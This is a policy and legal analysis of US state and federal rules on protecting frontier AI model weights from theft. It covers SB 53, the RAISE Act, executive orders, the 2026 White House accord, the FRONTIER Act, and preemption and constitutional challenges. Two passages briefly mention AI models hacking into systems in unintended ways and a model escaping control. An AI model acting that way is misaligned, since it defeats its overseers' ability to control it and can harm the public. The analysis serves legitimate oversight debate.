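Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes using SB 53 as the model for a federal law, but most of its objections apply to the state law too. It points out that a large company could publish a framework that amounts to doing almost nothing, because it considers the risks unimportant, and still comply fully. Even if the company identified a substantial catastrophic risk in a model it was already selling, the law would not by itself require it to reduce the risk. A company that finds a promise inconvenient can also drop it by publishing a new policy.

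The group contrasted this with the first version of the RAISE Act, which would have required reasonable safety protocols and cybersecurity protections. New York's legislators later replaced those requirements with California's approach, so no state now has the minimum that the group wanted. Illinois has since adopted the outside audits the group called for, which partly addresses its complaint about verification but not its complaint about standards. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, also remarked to Nolan on "how low the floor SB 53 sets is" while accusing OpenAI of breaking the law.

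Anthropic makes the main argument on the other side, that SB 53 keeps companies from quietly abandoning their commitments when models become more capable or competition gets harder. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy faced only criticism. Now it can owe a penalty, and if it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it emphasized that developers would be publicly accountable for their commitments. Anthropic has an interest in making this argument, since it already followed most of these practices, but critics such as Americans for Responsible Innovation also acknowledge that SB 53 holds developers legally accountable to their own commitments.

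Publication also lets people compare companies. If one developer says it aims to stop criminal syndicates and another names no attacker, a customer or journalist can ask the second company why. Regulators can collect the best practices and write them into a later law. A fixed standard, by contrast, could have quickly gone out of date or required companies to buy the wrong defenses.

This defense works reasonably well for testing and release decisions, because outsiders can see the model and often try it themselves. It works less well for weights, because the public can compare only the companies' descriptions of their security, which the companies have good reasons to keep vague. A developer that promises less also runs less legal risk, so penalizing broken promises partly discourages developers from making promises. Legislators could reduce that problem by requiring a minimum level of protection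 for models that a developer's own tests show to be useful for weapons, and by having an outside team try to steal the weights.

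## What does the federal government require for weight security?

Federal law doesn't set a minimum level of protection for model weights either. For about a year, the government required the largest developers to report how they protected their weights, and in January 2025 it issued a rule restricting where they could send the weights. President Donald Trump's administration ended both measures within months of taking office. Most federal measures since then have been voluntary. The exceptions are contract terms for companies that sell to the military, and general laws that punish thieves but require little of the companies they steal from.

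### The reporting duty of 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can't by itself command a private company, so this one directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from AI developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defense.

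The duty applied to companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. Each company had to tell the government who owned and possessed the weights, what "physical and cybersecurity measures" protected them, and how the company defended the training run against sophisticated threats. The same reports had to include the results of safety tests. Until NIST published testing guidance, those results had to cover any tests of whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop or use biological weapons.

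The order's first example of a dual-use model was one that substantially lowered the barrier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons. A model met the definition even if the company's safeguards kept ordinary users from its dangerous abilities, which is the right way to assess a model that someone might steal.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, computing power determined who had to report. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data it was 10^23. EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3, released in 2024, used about 10^24 operations, ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one. California, New York and Illinois later adopted the general threshold but set no separate one for biological models.

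Biden's order did not require any particular level of security. A developer could have truthfully reported that its defenses were poor, and Commerce would have had no power under this provision to make it improve them. The Defense Production Act makes it a crime to willfully withhold the information, with a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so the threat of prison is presumably the stronger deterrent.

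In January 2024, the White House said that Commerce had begun using the act to compel reports. That September, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the regulation when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a broader shift since then, from AI safety toward security against outside threats such as cyberattacks. No later order has restored weight reporting, though it might have been expected to survive that shift.

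### The export rule of January 2025

A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on advanced chips and "certain closed" model weights (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). The controls relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government require a license before a company sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. Under export law, sending a file to a foreign server counts as an export.

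The rule created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models were exempt, as the law firm Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. A developer needed a license to send controlled weights to any foreign country, unless an exception applied. The exceptions covered low-risk destinations and approved recipients that took certain security measures, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. The rule also set security conditions for storing advanced models in countries with a higher risk of diversion.

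Those conditions were the closest the federal government has come to a general security standard for commercial weights, but they applied only to copies abroad. A company that kept its weights on poorly protected servers in the United States would not have broken the rule, and the license requirement was unlikely to stop a hacker from stealing them. The rule was designed mainly for developers that chose to run their models in foreign data centers, where a local partner or government might gain access to the weights.

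This requirement also depended on computing power, regardless of a model's capabilities in chemistry or biology. An older part of the export regulations, still in force, requires a license to export any item, however ordinary, if the exporter knows that the recipient will use it to develop or produce chemical or biological weapons. That rule could cover a deliberate transfer of weights, but a company whose weights are stolen hasn't knowingly exported anything.

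Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the January rule. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. The department objected that the rule would burden American companies and offend countries it placed in a lower tier. These objections mostly concerned the chip controls, but the decision also ended the controls on weights.

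### What the current programs cover

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommends actions to federal agencies and does not bind companies. It recommends that the defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies help developers protect their innovations from hackers and insiders, though that recommendation doesn't single out weights. It also calls for high-security data centers that could withstand attacks by the most capable governments, which is roughly the aim of RAND's SL5, but these would be for military and intelligence work. The plan calls for evaluating whether frontier models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, but it doesn't tie the results to a required level of security.

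The plan did propose using the government's buying power over frontier models, though for a different purpose. According to the law firm Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), models the government buys would have to reflect "objective truth" rather than ideological bias.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small unit within NIST that began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, is largely responsible for the evaluations. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI let NIST examine major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not include every frontier company and did not provide for public reporting on the tests. In May 2026, NIST announced that major technology companies would share unreleased models for national security and public safety testing, but the announcement later disappeared from the Commerce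 Department's website, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*. The published descriptions of the tests concern what a model can do, which testers can often learn by using the model on the company's own servers, without examining how the company stores the weights.

Trump went further in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its stated policy includes protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". The order creates a voluntary program under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities,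 so a model that was excellent at designing toxins but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The order does not mention weights, or chemical or biological weapons.

The executive order on early government access to frontier AI models calls for protections against leaks and insiders, but as conditions on the government's own access. Those conditions matter because each additional place that holds a model or details about it gives thieves another target. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) listed the handling of weights among the questions the order left open, and the Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

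The detailed framework might answer some of these questions, or it might contain no terms on weight security, but the public can't read it. A White House official told Semafor, in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, that officials had finished it by the 1 August deadline, and they then planned to brief companies privately. It was still unreleased in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

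The order rules out using its program to create mandatory licensing, but some critics doubt that participation is optional in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the program voluntary "in name only". In June, the government temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, an episode that the Brennan Center (2026) described as chaotic. The government also reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). After seeing these interventions, a company might well agree to requests it could legally refuse. However, both interventions concerned who could use a model and did not tell developers how to store it.

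NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum that Trump signed three days after the June order, comes closer to addressing weight security. It directs defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with companies on the security of data centers and advanced AI technologies. The Congressional Research Service says this could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support. This help could improve weight security more than another published promise would, but the memorandum only instructs officials, and companies may decline the help.

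### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it imposes no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance, although Trump called it "morally binding".

Each company promised four layers of control:

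1. It will monitor its models' capabilities and behavior in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them too.
4. A committee of independent board members will oversee the work and receive the reports.

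The accord quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) covers monitoring for biological and chemical dangers, but it does not specify what a company must do when it finds one, beyond fixing "any issues". None of the accord's four layers mentions weights or theft.

An earlier pledge did mention model weights. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, compares the accord with voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from many of the same companies in July 2023. The companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights", to limit access to employees who needed it, and to keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. The state laws' phrase "unreleased model weights" closely follows this wording. The federal government therefore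 obtained a more specific promise about weights in 2023, when the models were much less capable, than in 2026.

Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that its drafters knew voluntary promises would not be enough, which was why Biden followed the pledge with an executive order. The new accord states that it "may make sense" to put its steps into law at some point.

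The administration has since added deadlines, which the companies agreed to at a later White House meeting, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, a Romanian report that cites Reuters. The companies agreed to appoint the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to settle minimum internal controls and hold a meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027. If they meet the first deadline, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. An auditor checking biosecurity monitoring could reasonably ask whether someone might steal the model and use it without monitoring, but the accord doesn't require the auditor to ask or the company to answer.

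The accord may be enforceable indirectly. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* reports the suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could punish a company for breaking a public promise. For weights, the FTC would find more to enforce in the companies' own policies, where some have promised specific controls. It would still have to show that the promise mattered to customers.

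Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that on the day of the signing, Trump also ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition of the term within 60 days. The order could affect the wording of later federal rules, but it doesn't create a security duty.

### Terms for military suppliers

The government can demand more of its suppliers than of companies in general. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, directs the Department of Defense to develop physical and cybersecurity standards for the AI systems it acquires and to add those standards to its procurement rules. The act's definition of the covered technology includes model weights, and the standards must address risks including insider threats and theft. Section 1513 deals more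 directly with stolen weights than any other federal measure since Biden's.

These terms apply when the department buys a model, regardless of what the model can do in chemistry or biology. A developer that doesn't sell to the department has no duty under them, and one that does will have none until the department writes the standards and includes them in a contract. The terms' value will also depend on which copies of the weights they cover. If a company protects a military copy to a very high standard but keeps the same weights on a less secure commercial server, a thief can steal them from that server.

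Defense contractors must protect certain sensitive defense information on their networks and report within 72 hours any cyber incident that affects it. These rules would cover a model that contained such information, perhaps because the developer had trained it on military data, but would not normally cover the general-purpose model the developer sells to other customers.

### What the theft laws ask of the victim

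Someone who steals weights almost certainly commits a federal crime. The most directly relevant statute, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, creates two offenses. Economic espionage is taking a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent, and it carries up to 15 years in prison. Theft of trade secrets requires an intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and it carries up to 10 years. The act also covers attempts and conspiracies, so prosecutors can bring charges even if no weights were taken.

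An employee who posted weights online out of anger or principle would not fit this scheme well. The leak would help no particular government, and the employee might not care whether anyone profited. Prosecutors could argue that competitors would obviously benefit, but they would still have to prove what the employee intended.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by breaking into a computer, but it works better against outsiders than insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed authorized access under the Act by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. An engineer with permission to read the weights who copied them for a foreign buyer might therefore not violate the Act, though the engineer could still face trade secret charges. Executive Order 14409 tells the Attorney General to prioritize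 computer crimes committed with AI but does not give similar priority to the theft of AI.

Linwei Ding's case shows how these laws work in practice. Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential material about the chips and software in the company's AI data centers while he was involved with technology companies in China. He pasted the material into a notes application, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Google did not discover the copying until long after it began. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking weights, and a weights file of several terabytes would have been too large for a notes application. But the information had been out of Google's control for more than three years by the time he was convicted, and that would be far too long for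 a model with dangerous biological knowledge.

Separate federal laws make it a crime to develop or possess chemical or biological weapons, and knowingly helping someone do so can also be a crime. A thief who gave stolen weights to a group they knew was making nerve agent could therefore face much more serious charges than theft. The developer would not face those charges unless it had also knowingly helped.

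None of these criminal laws specifies how a company must protect its weights or requires it to report a theft. Trade secret law does give companies an incentive to protect them, because information qualifies as a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. A developer that left its weights on an open server could lose the protection. The same condition applies to a developer's suit against the thief under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which can provide damages and court orders against further use. A developer that fails to meet the condition loses a remedy for its own loss, whereas under SB 1047 the state could have sued it. Courts also judge the measures by what is reasonable to protect a business asset, not the public.

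Securities law may require earlier disclosure than any of the AI laws. Under a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule, a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. The theft of a frontier model from Google or Meta might well qualify the day after it happened, while the state AI laws would require no disclosure until someone was hurt. The rule allows a delay if the Attorney General finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. It doesn't apply to privately held developers, and a model that is dangerous to the public could still be worth too little for its theft to matter to a very large company's investors.

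### State and federal measures compared

The entries for the state laws describe the duties of large frontier developers.

| Measure | Trigger | Security standard for weights | Reporting | Enforcement | Attacker in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in effect) | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The company's own published framework | Theft that causes death or injury, within 15 days | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation | Insiders and outsiders, with no level of skill specified |
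| Amended RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same kind of theft, within 72 hours | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 (main duties from 2028) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, with a yearly compliance audit | Same kind of theft, within 72 hours | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Same as SB 53 |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | Reasonable protections, given the model's risks | Theft that raises the risk of critical harm, within 72 hours | Attorney General; court orders, and penalties mainly after harm | Includes advanced persistent threats |
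| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Over 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | None | Continuing reports on how the company protects weights | Criminal penalties for withholding information | Sophisticated threats to the training run |
| January 2025 export rule (abandoned) | Sending closed weights abroad, above 10^26 operations | Conditions on storage in some countries | License applications | Export-control penalties | Foreign recipients who might divert the weights |
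| Executive Order 14409 program (voluntary) | Advanced cyber capability | Unpublished | Unpublished | None in the order | Mainly people who use AI to hack |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Signing the accord | None | Auditors report to a board committee | None of its own; possibly the FTC | People who misuse models, and models that hack |
| Defense authorization act, fiscal year 2026 | Selling AI to the Department of Defense | Standards that the department must write | Depends on the contract | Contract remedies | Includes insiders and thieves |
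| Trade secret and computer crime laws | Theft or intrusion, including attempts | None, but trade secret protection requires "reasonable measures" | None | Federal prosecution; lawsuits by the owner | Insiders, hackers and foreign agents |

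## Can federal law or the Constitution displace the state duties?

Congress could override the state duties on model weights with an ordinary statute, but by early December 2026 it had not passed one. President Trump has tried to restrain state AI laws through an executive order, and a House bill would replace much of what California, New York and Illinois require. A developer could also argue in court that parts of the state laws violate the Constitution.

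### How federal law overrides state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law preempts, or prevails over, conflicting state law. In *express preemption*, a federal statute explicitly bars states from regulating a subject. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives the example of the Airline Deregulation Act, which bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services.

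Courts can also find preemption where Congress didn't state it expressly. *Field preemption* applies when federal law governs a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state regulation. In 1983, the Supreme Court held that the federal government occupies the field of nuclear safety, but the Court let California block new reactors because the state's reasons were economic. *Conflict preemption* applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

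None of these doctrines seems to displace the state duties on model weights today. Congress has not barred states from regulating their security, and existing federal measures are too few and narrow to occupy the field. There is no obvious conflict either, because a developer can satisfy trade secret law or a defense contract and still follow its own published framework.

An executive order cannot preempt a state statute by itself, because the Supremacy Clause gives priority only to the Constitution, treaties and federal laws. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas was not bound by a memorandum from President George W. Bush telling state courts to comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice. Agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only within the authority Congress has given them.

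People who disagree about AI regulation largely agree that an executive order alone cannot stop states from regulating AI. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which opposes preemption, made this argument in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute also said Congress has the ultimate authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

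### The failed moratorium and the December 2025 order

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to impose a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. A second attempt that year also failed.

On 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving money from the federal government's $42.5 billion broadband program for anything other than building networks.

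The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. The task force could sue on the grounds that a state law is illegal, unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or is preempted by existing federal regulations, according to an internal memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. Such a suit could lead to a binding ruling against a state law, but developers still have to comply until a court rules.

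The closest thing to a test so far is a lawsuit over Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* reports that xAI sued in April 2026, before the law took effect, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The department argued that the law itself required and authorized discrimination, and no similar argument applies to a duty to secure model weights.

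Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The suits may have helped change the law without establishing that the federal government had the power to override it.

The department does not appear to have sued California over SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's account of the year's disputes mentions a federal suit only against Colorado. The effect of the funding condition is less clear. In June, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the administration's effort as stalled in the courts and the broadband program as still legally uncertain, but reported no decision to withhold money over a frontier AI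 law. A state that lost money could argue that Congress never authorized such a condition when it created the program.

In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's "is impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the commission is right about Colorado, its reasoning would be hard to extend to state laws on weight security, because federal consumer law forbids deceptive business practices and a company doesn't deceive anyone by describing its security truthfully and then following that description.

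### The June 2026 draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated what happened at or after a model's deployment (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

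That division does not work well for weights. Protecting them during training is plainly part of development. But once a developer starts selling access to the model, the model has been deployed while the weights remain unreleased on the developer's servers. A state could then have claimed authority over the same file on the day the product launched. Trahan's office apparently didn't intend this, because it described the three states' frontier laws as ones the bill would "federalize". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the draft could preempt all three.

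In return, the draft offered federal rules similar to the state ones. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks covering, among other things, the cybersecurity of nonpublic model weights, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Licensed auditors would have checked compliance every six months, twice as often as in Illinois. The framework and audit requirements would have expired after three years along with the freeze, unless Congress renewed them.

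Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the draft turned the states' minimum protections into a federal ceiling. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not be the basis for productive dialogue. Software industry groups supported it.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require for weights

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft was then split into 11 bills so that different committees could handle them. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which covers catastrophic risk, reached the House on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee that day. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

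The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer carries out "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", and requires the developer to comply with the framework. This closely follows SB 53, but several of the surrounding provisions are stronger than SB 53's.

| | Enacted state laws | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
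|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard | None | A Commerce official must set minimum requirements for frameworks |
| When a theft is reportable | After it causes death or injury | When someone gains unauthorized access to the weights |
| Deadline | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Yearly compliance audit, in Illinois only | Yearly compliance audit; the largest developers also face an assessment of whether their measures are adequate |
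| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation; $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately |
| Court orders in the penalty provisions | No | Yes |

The reporting rule would fill the most serious gap in the state laws. A developer would have to tell the Commerce Department within three days of forming a reasonable belief that an intruder had copied a dangerous model, even if nobody had been hurt. Like California's July 2025 draft, the rule has no severity threshold, but it covers only frontier models.

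How much the minimum requirements would add depends on rules that a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have to issue within 180 days. The rules would have to cover every topic that a framework must address, including model weights. They could require defenses against a particular class of attacker, or only list the headings that a document must contain. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow", which gives some support to the second possibility.

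For the largest companies, a licensed outside organization would assess whether the framework and other measures achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". That could be much more useful than checking whether a company kept its own promises. However, the bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company could argue that a very useful model qualifies even if its weights are poorly protected. The duty also applies only to companies that, over the previous three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

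The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could make the order depend on whether specified security measures were in place, and so could presumably tell a company to stop training until it had secured the weights.

The bill is weaker than SB 53 in one respect. Its ban on false statements covers only the report that accompanies a new model. A company that falsely said elsewhere that nobody had stolen its weights would not violate the ban, although it might violate general laws against deception.

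### Which state duties the bill would override

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The incidents expressly include unauthorized access to weights. Unlike the June draft, the section has no three-year limit.

According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315. But a state could reasonably argue that the word "new" protects obligations already enacted when Congress acts. A developer would reply that, on this reading, the clause would have little effect on the laws it targets. The final wording would need to settle this, since courts usually give more weight to a statute's text than to a sponsor's summary.

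If the clause does cover existing laws, states would ordinarily lose their authority on the day the bill became law, because the clause has no delayed starting date. But large developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. For part of that year, a developer might have no enforceable framework duty under state or federal law.

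The list of preempted subjects covers disclosing, auditing and reporting, but not securing model weights. A state that revived SB 1047's requirement of "reasonable" protections, without any publication or audit duty, could argue that section 9 doesn't apply. A developer could answer that Congress had given the Under Secretary the job of setting minimum requirements for weight security, so a stricter state standard would obstruct the federal scheme. The state's argument seems somewhat stronger, because Congress would have listed what it wanted to preempt and left out security.

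The bill also preserves laws that don't target AI developers, so California could still bring cases like its November suit against OpenAI. It does not list whistleblower protection among the subjects it preempts. State attorneys general who opted in could receive incident reports and sue for federal penalties and injunctions. For weight security, the bill would therefore replace weak state rules with mostly stronger federal ones and give states more ways to enforce them.

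The main objection is that states would no longer be able to improve the disclosure, audit and reporting rules. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's coverage thresholds but not lower them. If a dangerous model later needed less computing power than the threshold, only Congress could extend the act to cover it, and a state that noticed the problem first might be unable to respond.

### Trahan's rework and the rival bills

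After the November elections, Trahan moved closer to her critics' position. On 19 November, she released a summary of changes that would convert the clause to "floor preemption", which would preempt weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting, and that Trahan might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

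A federal floor would probably not preserve the states' current rules on stolen weights, because the federal reporting rule is stricter, but it would let California pass a stronger law later. Deciding which law is "more protective" would be difficult, because a state law might set a shorter reporting deadline but cover fewer thefts, or require audits every six months but require less of the auditor. Congress could avoid some litigation by requiring courts to compare the laws one duty at a time and by naming an official to make the first decision.

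Other proposals divide the authority differently. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft in March that would preempt state law only where the two conflict, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Anthropic has privately circulated a bill that would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The bill would let the government ask a judge to halt a model over a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from control, according to Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). That list omits chemical weapons, which all three state laws include.

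In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) released an outline of another AI bill. The outline has no operative text, so the bill's effect on the state laws will depend on its eventual wording.

Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. This makes the broad preemption that Trump wants less likely and a federal floor more likely. But opponents in the Senate can usually force supporters to find 60 votes, and Trump can veto a bill he dislikes. If every member voted, an override would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so 56 Democratic senators would need 11 Republicans to join them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)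 identifies some openings for bipartisan legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain.

The case for one national rule is stronger for model weights than for most AI subjects, because a company has one security program per model and a weapon built with a stolen copy could kill people in any state. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican legislator who opposes broad preemption, said at a December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, said at the same event that the important thing was a harmonized national approach.

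The trade group's cost estimate is less persuasive here. The group claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That figure covers state AI laws of every kind and depends on the group's own assumptions, so it is no reason to think that three similar duties to publish and follow a security plan cost very much.

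Butler answered at the panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections, which would give companies consistency without lowering standards. States can also argue more simply that they should keep their laws in the meantime because Congress has promised a federal standard for years without enacting one.

### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts have inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate commerce too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this the *dormant Commerce Clause*.

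A developer might challenge SB 53 by arguing that California is regulating data centers in other states. The company can't keep one secure copy for Californians and a less secure one for everyone else, because a thief who takes either gets the model. The developer would say that if California can set security rules for a server in Texas, every other state can too, and the strictest state will effectively govern the whole country.

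The Supreme Court rejected much of this reasoning in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in very small enclosures, and farmers in other states raised nearly all the pork that Californians ate. The Court upheld the law, holding that its effect on how out-of-state farmers did business was not enough to strike it down. The justices focused on whether a state favored its own companies, and SB 53 does not. Several of the largest developers are headquartered in California and face the same duties as their competitors.

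The farmers in *Ross* could avoid California's law by not selling pork there. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by whether it trains a model and does not mention sales in the state, so a company with no sales or other connection to California would have a stronger objection than the farmers did. It might also rely on the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a neutral law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Most of the justices in *Ross* left that test in place.

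The burden would be hard to prove, however, because the state laws let each company choose its own defenses, and one framework can probably satisfy all three states. SB 1047 would have imposed a heavier burden, but many states can impose a general duty of reasonable protection without contradicting one another. A challenge would be much stronger if, say, one state required developers to deposit a copy of the weights with an outside custodian and another prohibited it.

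### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts review other compelled statements more strictly.

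A developer's best precedent is probably *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A federal appeals court ruled that California had likely violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court considered these reports to be opinions on controversial questions. A developer could argue that SB 53 also makes it take a position in a disputed scientific and political debate, by requiring it to state publicly that its product might help someone kill more than 50 people.

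This is a serious objection to the framework's risk assessments, but a weaker one to the provision on weights. A company that describes who can read a file, how it approves access and whether it monitors copying is reporting facts about its own practices. Those facts could embarrass the company without being controversial in the courts' sense. The company can also redact sensitive details, which makes the requirement less burdensome. A court that struck down the duty to publish risk assessments might still leave the security provision in place if it found that the two could operate separately.

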